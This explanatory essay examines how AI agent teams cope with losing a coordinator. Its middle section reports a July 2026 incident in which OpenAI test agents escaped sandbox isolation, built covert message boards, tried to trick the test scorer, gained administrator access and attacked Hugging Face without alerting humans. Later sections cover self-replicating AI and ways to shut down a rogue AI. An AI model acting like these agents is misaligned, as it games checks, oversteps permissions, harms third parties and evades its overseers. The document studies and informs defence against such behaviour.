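| Software bugs | 0.506 | −2% | +3% | −12% |

Peers that could talk to each other did about as well as the coordinated team, or better, on all five sets of tasks. Even on the finance questions, they got nearly all the benefit of having a coordinator. Three agents without contact did worse than the coordinated team on every set. An attacker who removed the coordinator but left the workers able to exchange messages might therefore do little lasting damage.

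Even where coordination lowers the score, losing the coordinator can do harm, depending on what the surviving agents do. In the Minecraft results, a lone agent would double the coordinated team's score, but three isolated agents would score 40 per cent less than the team. On command-line jobs, both arrangements beat the coordinated team, with independent agents scoring 0.350, a lone agent 0.344 and the coordinated team 0.278.

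The measure has a serious weakness because Kim and colleagues compared teams built separately and did not remove a coordinator during a task. A surviving worker might have only its own part of the job and might wait for instructions that never arrive. The immediate loss could then be total, even if the team could later reorganise and recover most of its ability. The smallest differences in the table may also be due to chance. The software results come from only 20 bugs per combination of model and layout, so a typical score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

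### How mistakes spread

A coordinator can also catch workers' mistakes before they reach the final answer. Kim and colleagues estimated how much errors multiplied in each layout compared with a single agent. The factor was 4.4 with a central coordinator, 5.1 in hybrid teams, 7.8 among peers and 17.2 for independent agents.

These error factors come from the agents' working records and reflect the extra work that coordination failures caused. Independent agents could not have given 17 times as many wrong answers, since a lone agent already failed about half the tasks. The corresponding ratio for failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The error factor also had no significant effect of its own on scores once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

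Independent agents had a 24.1 per cent rate of overlooking information they had already established, compared with 11.2 per cent for peers and 8.3 per cent for coordinated teams. Peers therefore provided most of the checking that a coordinator did. Hybrid teams had the most trouble with coordination, such as misread messages and conflicts over tasks, at a rate of 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for teams with only a central coordinator.

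### Faulty workers and faulty leaders

A coordinator that checks every agent's work can also spread its own mistakes to the whole team. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, using six team designs running on the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made one member faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it introduced subtle errors or by altering its messages before the others received them.

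Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in teams that passed work down a line, by 10.5 per cent in teams of equals, and by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent could compare several versions of an answer. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams, 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two methods, but still ranks them as the most resilient.

The faulty agent in these tests was a worker. Huang and colleagues also corrupted the coordinator, the agent that assigned tasks, in two of the designs. On programming problems, one design scored 22.0 out of 100 with a faulty coordinator and 26.8 with a faulty worker, and the other scored 25.3 and 29.3. A faulty coordinator did more harm in both designs, but the difference was only seven or eight of the 164 problems.

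Teams could also recover from a faulty worker without replacing it. In one design, a faulty worker cut the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. Telling the agents to challenge each other's work and adding an inspector to correct their messages brought the score back to 75.0.

Even a leader that works as intended can make some answers worse. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) examines a controller that can reopen a discussion after the agents have given their first answers. In one test on social judgements, most agents were wrong at first in 172 cases, and the team corrected 49 of them. But the team also changed 23 correct majorities to wrong answers, so the net gain was 26.

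How a team behaves under a faulty coordinator is a poor guide to how it behaves without one. Workers may notice when orders stop and look for a new coordinator, but they can keep following bad orders without noticing that anything is wrong. *OrchestraBench* (2026), a test of how teams handle coordination failures, points out that a task sent to the wrong agent can still produce a plausible answer. The octopus experiments showed a similar difference between a damaged brain and a missing one.

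### When an agent crashes

A crash is closer to the loss of a hub, because the agent stops completely. In *PANDA*, Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026) gave teams with ten workers questions that required information from two Wikipedia pages. They set a 50 per cent chance of a crash at each step and ensured that at least one agent crashed during every task.

Three existing systems completed none of the tasks. One of them, Magentic-One, has a central coordinator, while another, AgentNet, passes work along a chain without one. Working without a coordinator therefore didn't protect a team when its software couldn't replace a lost member. PANDA, which Laws and Nita-Rotaru designed to recover from crashes, completed every task whether its agents worked under a coordinator, in a chain or as a fully connected group of peers.

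A crash stopped Magentic-One whether each worker could search all of Wikipedia or only half of it. A worker that always returned irrelevant search results did less damage. When every worker could search all of Wikipedia, the system answered 45.0 per cent of questions correctly with the faulty worker, about the same as the 42.5 per cent without a fault. When each could search only half, the faulty worker cut the score from 25.5 to 6.5 per cent, because the others could not make up for it as easily.

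PANDA's agents find crashes by regularly contacting each other. If an agent doesn't answer, the one that contacted it asks several others to try. If they also fail, the group removes the silent agent after a time limit, though an agent removed by mistake can announce that it is still running. The expected time to detect a crash is

detection time = T × e ÷ (e − 1) ≈ 1.58 × T

where T is the interval between checks and e is about 2.718. With checks every second, detection would take about 1.6 seconds on average. The team then gives the unfinished work to a spare member or recruits a new one. In separate tests, PANDA assembled whole teams within milliseconds, even from a pool of a million agents, so finding a substitute need not take long.

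Laws and Nita-Rotaru don't report recovery times, but their task times allow a rough estimate. With crashes, a PANDA team under a coordinator took about 28 seconds per task. Without crashes, it finished 200 tasks in 464.5 seconds while working on five at a time, or about 12 seconds per task. The crashes may therefore have added about 16 seconds per task, though this estimate is uncertain because the workloads may have differed and a task could involve several crashes.

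The paper does not specify whether any of the crashed agents was a coordinator, but it describes how PANDA could replace one. The coordinator regularly saves the plan, the finished results and a list of work in progress to another agent. If the coordinator crashes, that agent starts a replacement from the last saved point. Laws and Nita-Rotaru don't report a separate test of this procedure.

If a coordinator crashes, how much work the team loses would depend mainly on what the coordinator had saved. Suppose this happens 40 minutes into an hour-long job. If it had saved its records every five minutes, the replacement would have to repeat at most five minutes of work. If it had saved nothing, the team might have to start again. In PANDA's peer layout, every member keeps the plan and the results, so no single crash can erase them.

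### Who can take over

In most of the teams that Kim and colleagues tested, the coordinator and workers were the same model with different instructions. Any worker could in principle take over if it received the coordinator's instructions and the saved plan. A team of identical agents only has to give an existing member a new role, as a group of servers does when it elects a new leader, whereas a honeybee colony has to raise a new queen.

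A replacement coordinator might not need to be the team's most capable member. Kim and colleagues also tested teams that mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company on web searches. For all three companies, strong workers under a weak coordinator did two to five percentage points better than weak workers under a strong coordinator. Differences this small on 100 searches could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that a team depends on an especially capable coordinator.

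The survivors may still depend on a hub that isn't an agent. In one experiment in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams of up to five agents chose their own work from a list of 20 programming tasks. No agent gave orders, but a central program showed everyone the list, prevented agents from starting tasks too early and ran the tests. The team's shared memory was still central, so an attacker who looked only for a lead agent would have missed the hub. Identical agents may also depend on the same inference provider, as the ten translating agents do.

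All these experiments used small teams, and coordination takes more work as teams grow. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents and found that one Gemini model did best with seven agents. Their formula predicts that a team of ten would need about 157 turns of reasoning and response for a task that takes a lone agent seven turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent on web development tasks.

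The results for teams without a coordinator are hard to apply to a swarm, because a swarm has far more pairs of agents that need to communicate. Three agents form three pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. A large group therefore couldn't easily replace its coordinator with a discussion among all its members. It might depend on its coordinator more than a small team does, or it might split into many small teams, each with its own coordinator, so that losing one would affect only a few agents.

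## The OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

In July 2026, a much larger group of AI agents organised itself at OpenAI without anyone planning it. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board shortly before these agents started, and the attack's main coordinators all stopped running partway through, so the incident gives a rough idea of what happens when a large group of agents loses a hub.

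The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and records. METR published its report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

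### How the agents found each other

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can exploit a given weakness in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in parallel, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. About 95 per cent of those in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The isolation failed because all the agents installed software through the same internal service, which did not fully separate its users.

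Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could not solve a task as intended looked for ways to trick the automated scorer and asked each other for help.

According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, the agents found within four hours a cheat that covered the whole test. But they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had reached their answers, so they spent the following days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI wasn't running. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

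### The board that OpenAI erased

Agents in training had been leaving each other notes on the same service since May, and by late June agents taking ExploitGym were using it to share what they had learned. A security alert led staff to this improvised board on 27 June, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

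On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents took the service down. Engineers discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and brought a rebuilt version online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI told METR that the repair erased every message on the old board. This was a side effect, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance.

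Testing resumed on 7 July, and the first agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 UTC. By 17:00 the next day, some agents were using a new board. At about 23:00, an agent that could not solve its task posted a request for help in a different part of the service. It did not know about the board already in use, and its written reasoning shows that it worked out for itself that the service could carry messages. The place where it posted became the main board, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

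This was reconstitution rather than failover, because nobody had prepared a spare board or left directions to one, and the new agents stored their messages in a different way. METR found a smaller example of reinvention on the board itself. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, and this time the idea spread.

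OpenAI later found, however, that agents had occasionally learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training had then reinforced the habit. The research model had been in training while an earlier board existed, so its weights probably included a tendency to look for other agents. The rebuild did not change those weights, so the new agents probably had the same tendency. Honeybees that lose their queen likewise rely on instinct rather than a spare queen. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents, but neither report compares them with agents trained without it.

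The rebuild did set the agents back. Their predecessors had gained administrator access to the service on 26 June, but the new agents did not gain it until 13 July, almost five days after they began using a board. OpenAI's repairs probably caused more of this delay than the loss of the messages did, because the old method of gaining access no longer worked.

### One main board and many coordinators

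OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages sent through the service between 7 and 13 July. METR thought this was consistent with what it had seen but did not check it closely. Agents also exchanged some files and messages on outside websites, though METR's searches suggest these carried only a small minority of the traffic. The board was therefore a hub for both communication and shared memory. The agents had other ways to reach each other, but nobody removed the main board during the attack, so there is no way to tell how quickly they would have switched to them.

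Command was more spread out. About ten hours after the main board opened, its founder passed its notes to a newly arrived agent that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer divided the work of tricking the scorer into projects and assigned other agents to them. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from about 20 per cent at the start to about 5 per cent by 11 July. Its influence extended beyond the assignments it sent, because agents passed its work on to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received assignments that originated with it.

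This agent did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. Other coordinators emerged on 11 July, including the first agent to run its own commands on the company's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part.

METR used AI to sort the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest period, and an agent could have several. Ninety-seven said they wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not check the AI's labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack looked useful to them, and removing the coordinators beforehand might have made the attack less orderly without preventing it.

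The agents also seem to have used the board mainly to share knowledge. A keyword search classed about 3,800 messages as coordination, such as claiming a task or asking others to wait, and about 37,400 as information or ideas.

The agents also developed informal rules for replacing a member that went silent. In one team, a single agent was responsible for a shared file. When the file disappeared and that agent did not respond, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file from its own copy. The first agent later returned and accepted the takeover. Raft similarly replaces a leader whose heartbeats stop, but the agents applied their rules much less strictly. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead.

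### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. METR's AI tools had picked out eleven of the roughly 700 attackers as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven were gone by early that day. Activity directed at Hugging Face then fell sharply.

METR does not know why the agents stopped. Many came from two batches that had started at different times, and the investigators found no discussion of a moment when many agents would run out of budget, so they think an outside process probably killed the agents. They did not examine the ends of the agents' records to confirm this, and the stop does not appear in OpenAI's timeline.

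Activity may also have fallen because the attack was revealing nothing useful about the scorer. The agent that had taken over from the board's founder seemed to lose interest after others found no link between Hugging Face's systems and their own test. METR thinks that the loss of agents and the lack of results both contributed. The loss of agents seems to have mattered more, because activity on most of the agents' other projects was also much lower on 12 and 13 July. If the lack of results had been the main cause, the agents would probably have returned to those projects.

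It is harder to tell how much the coordinators mattered, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time. A better test would have stopped the eleven coordinators and left the board and the other attackers running. If activity had then fallen by far more than 2 per cent, the loss of coordination would have been the likely reason.

The survivors could still do serious damage. OpenAI recorded agents collecting more credentials from Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of 12 July. At 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after the mass stop, agents downloaded private source code. The attack therefore continued after the group lost its coordinators, but the survivors were building on access that the group had already gained. They might not have been able to carry out the whole attack without the coordinators.

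A new coordinator was also active by 13 July. It directed agents in a renewed effort to take over OpenAI's shared service. METR believes, with less confidence, that it also directed agents in what remained of the Hugging Face attack. METR thinks the coordinator also developed a digital signature system after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Botnet operators build a trusted key into their malware, but nobody had vouched for the senders using these keys, so the agents could prove only that two messages came from the same sender.

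### After Hugging Face shut the agents out

On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and contacted a cloud company to lock them out of an outside machine they had been using. Some agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait, and one reported the loss on the message board. These steps ended the attack on Hugging Face but only contained the agents, because they and their board were still running at OpenAI. That same day, agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's shared service.

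The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, a later group of agents found the main board and adopted the signing method. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found technical material that earlier agents had left on the service and used it to become administrators again.

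The rebuild of 6 July erased the shared memory, so the next agents had to invent a new board. The new board outlasted many of the agents that created it, and even a different model could use it. Stopping a group of agents but leaving their shared records in place may give the next group a head start.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. The next day they found evidence linking their own agents to the Hugging Face attack. They disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They later removed the shared service from the research environment. Because they also stopped the test, their response doesn't show whether the agents would have built another board after losing the storage areas.

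By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly stopped all work with the family of research models involved and locked away the weights. Staff then found one more, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July.

### What the agents could not replace

The agents could replace a board or a coordinator, but they depended on OpenAI to run them and to supply new members.

| Function | What the agents relied on | What happened after a loss |
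|---|---|---|
| Command | Several coordinators at a time | Another coordinator was active by the next day |
| Communication | One main board on OpenAI's service | After the earlier board disappeared, new agents were using another within about 20 hours of starting |
| Shared memory | The same board | The messages erased on 6 July did not come back |
| Execution | Inference at OpenAI | Coordinators and workers stopped alike |
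| Replenishment | New batches that OpenAI launched | Blocking the test ended the supply of new agents from it |

Some agents used outside machines to store files or pass on requests, but neither report describes an agent copying its weights or running itself elsewhere. One company could therefore halt them all, as with the ten translating agents. The group grew only because OpenAI kept launching agents, with further batches on 10 and 11 July. Without new agents, the board would have emptied as its members finished their tasks or ran out of budget.

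OpenAI controlled this hub throughout, yet 11 days passed between the first use of the new board and the decision to stop the test. Nobody with the authority to stop it had understood what the agents were doing. After the alert, OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down the last version of the model. It was still developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by task or agent type. Because the agents depended on OpenAI's inference, the company could shut them all down, but it first had to notice the problem and know everything that was running.

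Stopping inference also doesn't stop ordinary programs that an agent has left behind. METR found scripts that sent information to the board after the agents that wrote them had finished. Such a script can't make new plans, but someone still has to find it and turn it off.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. The company estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate after learning what to look for.

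### The limits of METR's evidence

METR had about 1,300 agent records and a copy of the main board. To check how complete these were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and linked almost all of them to an agent in their records. They had much less evidence about the earlier board, because they saw only one agent's record from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's word that the rebuild had erased the messages. OpenAI also ended the review period on 13 July, so they did not study the agents that found the main board after that date. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but METR judged that it had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text.

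A more serious weakness is that the investigators could not read most of the material themselves. Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied for the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

METR also worried that Sol had made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. Sol chose the eleven coordinators, and the estimate that one agent sent 10 per cent of assignments combines two ways of classifying messages. If Sol exaggerated, the coordinators may have mattered less than METR's account suggests.

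The mass stop on 12 July was probably real. Some agents' records end too early, which could make an agent appear to stop while it was still running. But only three of the 100 messages METR checked seem to have been sent after the sender's record had ended.

### How alarming was the incident?

OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also pointed out that its public products have safeguards that it had switched off for the test. In its own experiments, adding the instructions and software used in those products could make the agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym.

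Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring its options somewhat cautiously. METR also found occasional restraint. When one agent asked on the message board whether it should email a real researcher to request access to data, another objected and the first dropped the idea.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* emphasises that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, which makes the incident look less like an outlier. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create improvised boards since at least May.

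METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Fortune had written in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. A search of all METR's records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that she had learned from the work that the attack involved more agents and message boards than previously known, and that some agents had volunteered to end their runs early to help others, according to Platformer. Her post contributed to a debate about whether lawmakers should do more to control the pace of AI development.

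OpenAI's review found that training had encouraged some of the behaviour behind the incident, though the exact combination of events may well be rare. The safeguards in OpenAI's products offer little reassurance, because the incident happened in research systems that ran without them. However, the agents had not found a general way to trick the scorer by 13 July, and METR saw only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. They still used the new board for 11 days before anyone began to stop them. A group that was trying to hide might have gone unnoticed for longer.

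## An AI copied across many computers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face all ran at OpenAI, so one company could stop them all. No single company could do that to an AI whose copies ran on other people's computers in many countries. Nobody has reported such a system outside a test, but people often have it in mind when they say a rogue AI, one that acts outside human control, would be impossible to switch off. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that an AI spreading across cheap devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to shut off.

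They are probably right about command, because identical copies could take over from one another. But each copy would still need electricity and hardware able to run it, and the group would need a supply of new machines to replace those it lost.

### How far self-copying had come by 2026

Palisade Research, a security research group, tested whether AI agents could install working copies of a model on other computers in an isolated network. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the best success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. In one run, copies of Qwen 3.6 spread to machines in four countries, and each successful move took about 50 minutes on average. Qwen 3.6 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. The version tested had 27 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.

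The 81 per cent figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, which has no access to its own weights and installed a copy of Qwen instead. The figure therefore measures how well Opus can copy a model, and doesn't show that Opus could escape from Anthropic. The researchers had also told the agents to make copies, so the tests don't show whether a model would try to do so on its own.

Palisade then simulated what would happen if agents kept spreading at the measured rate and never ran out of targets. Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit because their test machines had weak defences and the agents knew which ones to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough graphics processors, and better defences would stop most attempts.

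Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, said that copying model files would attract attention because they are so large. He gave the example of sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new machine.

Small models would be easier to hide, and Zhou and Freeman tested how close such models were to copying themselves onto household devices such as TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if the models kept improving at their past rate. They thought a system spreading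 this way might take days to double in size, far slower than in Palisade's simulation.

Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments were simplified and don't show self-replication, and that the controlling model ran elsewhere. If the controlling model runs elsewhere, the system still has a hub that a defender could cut off. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and O'Reilly notes that malware has copied itself for decades. By late 2026, AI systems could complete the whole process under easy conditions, but these tests did not show that they could sustain it against competent defenders.

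### What it takes to run one copy

The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has one trillion parameters. If each takes up 4 bits, a common level of compression, the weights need

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 500 GB

A high-end graphics card for a home computer has 24 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill 21 cards. The model also needs some memory for the text it is working on.

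Suppose 21 home computers hold one piece of the model each. To produce one token of text, each computer does its share of the calculation and sends the result to the next. The last one sends the new token back to the first, which makes 21 hops. At 50 milliseconds a hop,

21 × 0.05 seconds = 1.05 seconds per token

This leaves out the time for the calculation itself. At that speed, writing 10,000 tokens takes almost three hours and writing a million takes 12 days. Reading is quicker, because the computers can process many tokens of existing text in one pass. The estimate roughly matches a result from 2022, when Petals, a system that lets volunteers share large models, ran a model of 176 billion parameters on consumer graphics cards over the internet at about one step per second.

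Engineers have several ways to reduce the delay:

- Choosing computers close to one another shortens each hop. At 10 milliseconds, a token takes 0.21 seconds.
- A small model on one computer can guess the next few tokens, and the large model can check them all in a single pass. If each pass yields four tokens on average, the delay falls to about a quarter of a second per token.
- Compressing the weights to 2 bits each would halve the memory, so 11 cards would be enough, but the model's answers would probably get worse.
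- The computers can work on 21 jobs at once, each at a different stage. Together they then produce about 20 tokens a second, but no single job finishes sooner.

Many large models, including Kimi K2, use only a small share of their parameters for each token. This reduces the amount of computation but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different parameters.

Splitting a model also makes each copy more fragile, because the copy stops working if any one of its computers fails. If each computer independently has a 98 per cent chance of staying on all day, the chance that all 21 do so is 0.98 to the power of 21, or about 65 per cent. Adding a second computer for every piece would raise the copy's chance of running all day to about 99 per cent, but would require 42 computers instead of 21.

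Smaller models avoid these problems. At 4 bits per parameter, the Qwen model from Palisade's tests needs 13.5 GB and fits on one card. Copying it would also be harder to notice, because at 100 megabits a second its weights would take 18 minutes to transfer, compared with 11 hours for the trillion-parameter model.

In a data centre, a single server can hold the whole trillion-parameter model. An Nvidia DGX B200 has eight chips with 1,440 GB of memory between them, almost three times what the model needs, and the chips exchange data far faster than computers can over the internet. A group of large models would therefore work much better in data centres than in homes. Data centres are big buildings at fixed addresses that use a lot of power, and their owners can check what customers run. The models wouldn't depend on data centres completely, because Apple has sold a desktop computer with up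 to 512 GB of memory since 2025, and two of those could replace the 21 cards, though few homes have one.

Whether the system has a hub therefore depends on the kind of copy.

| Kind of copy | Where it runs | If the internet goes down | If data centres close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | One home computer | Keeps running, but out of contact | Keeps running |
| Large model in pieces | 21 or more home computers | Stops at once | Keeps running |
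| Large model in one piece | One data-centre server | Keeps running while the server has power | Stops |

A group of small models comes closest to having no hub. But in Zhou and Freeman's tests, small models were the ones that couldn't reliably complete the whole sequence. An AI able to threaten whole countries would be more likely to need data-centre hardware, at least until smaller models catch up. Identical copies would also share any flaw in their weights, which would expose them to common-cause failure.

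### When Bitcoin lost its largest cluster

If governments closed the data centres that such an AI relied on most, it might move to others. Bitcoin, also a distributed system, kept running after it lost its largest cluster of machines in 2021, when China banned Bitcoin mining. Miners are computers that compete to add the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's ledger, and their owners earn new coins when they win.

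The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group that tracks where miners operate, put China's share of Bitcoin's computing power at 44 per cent in May 2021 and at zero by July. Total computing power fell by about half between mid-May and early July. Bitcoin kept running because miners elsewhere had the same ledger and rules, but the average time between new blocks rose from the usual ten minutes or so to about 14 minutes just before 3 July. The software then made the competition about 28 per cent easier, as its rules require when blocks come too slowly, and the pace recovered.

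Computing power took until about December to return to its earlier peak, roughly five months after its lowest point. The software had adapted within weeks, but the machines needed new buildings and electricity. Many Chinese owners shipped theirs abroad, often to hosting companies that charge for space, power and maintenance. The United States' share rose from about 17 per cent in April to 35 per cent in August. Some miners stayed in China and hid, and by September the country again had about a fifth of the total, according to the Cambridge group's figures.

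The ban also gave the surviving miners a reason to expand. The network pays the same number of coins per block no matter how many miners compete, so when half the computing power disappeared, each remaining machine earned about twice as many coins.

This is good evidence that a system can survive losing nearly half its capacity if each member can work alone. It is weaker evidence that a rogue AI would recover as well as the miners did. The ban forced miners to switch off their machines but left the machines intact, and their owners could openly sign contracts with hosts abroad. An AI that governments were trying to destroy would have to deceive its hosts, pay people willing to break the law, or hijack machines. International pressure on hosting companies, which was absent in the mining case, could therefore slow the AI's recovery even if nobody could find every copy.

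### Three responses with worldwide reach

If an AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025) examined three of them for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people often propose such "wild options" without asking whether they would work or do more harm than good. For the RAND paper, he assumed an AI that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat and could survive without human maintenance. He considered only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, which ruled out, for example, cutting power to particular data centres.

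The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, creating sudden high voltages in wires that can destroy the attached electronics. At full strength, the pulse could create 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings.

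One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them. Even then, nobody could know in advance how much equipment would fail.

The pulses would do enormous damage to people. They could knock out power grids and communications that people would need to survive and to fight the AI, while any shielded machines kept working. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and strike back. Vermeer concluded that using the pulses may not be a viable option. Governments would need a very large number of weapons unless they knew where the AI was running, in which case they could cut the power there instead.

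### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown is meant to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considered three methods, which governments could combine.

One option is to make the largest network operators withdraw their routes, the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. If they all did so at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all these companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. A capable AI might also set up routes through smaller networks.

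Another option is to shut down the root servers of DNS, the address book whose failure disrupted AWS in October 2025. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thought this might be the more tractable approach. Many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. People depend on DNS because names are easier to remember than numerical addresses, but an AI could store the addresses, so the shutdown might hinder people more than the AI.

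The third is to disconnect the physical links. Vermeer estimated that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks meet, and some important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most internet traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links, so some connections would survive. He considered a complete physical shutdown infeasible.

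Any of these measures would also disrupt payments, public safety, industrial control systems and military communications. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet.

A network shutdown would immediately halt a model split across home computers, because its pieces could no longer exchange results. A small model on one graphics card, or a large one on a single server, would continue with whatever it could do locally, which might be a great deal if it already controlled a factory or a power station.

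### Sending AI against the rogue AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that spread through the same computers as the rogue AI. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin" and credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would use up the computing power that the rogue needs. The other, a hunter-killer AI, would search for copies of the rogue and delete them. German police used a similar method against the Emotet botnet, but they controlled its servers, while a hunter-killer would have to break into machines that the rogue was defending.

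In principle, these programs could reach any computer the rogue could reach, and they would damage infrastructure less than the other options. The main danger is that they might also get out of control. A hunter-killer with strict limits might lose to an opponent without any, but one with few limits could become a second rogue AI. Digital vermin could carry a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue might find the switch and use it.

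Governments could give a hunter-killer whole data centres to run in, while the rogue AI might have to collect computing power from scattered machines. This advantage could make up for the limits on the hunter-killer, but nobody has built one to test this. Vermeer judged specialised AI relatively more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but called it highly speculative.

He suggested using the options in layers, for example sending in the hunter-killer first, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The hunter-killer would have to go before the internet restrictions because it also needs the network to reach its targets. He concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on preventing such a crisis.

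### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND also examined how officials might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and most of the others were policy analysts.

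The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants did not know who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and were taking over factories.

In the first round, the participants struggled most to decide whom to respond to. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in securing networks as quickly as possible. They saw these responses as incompatible, but identified some steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

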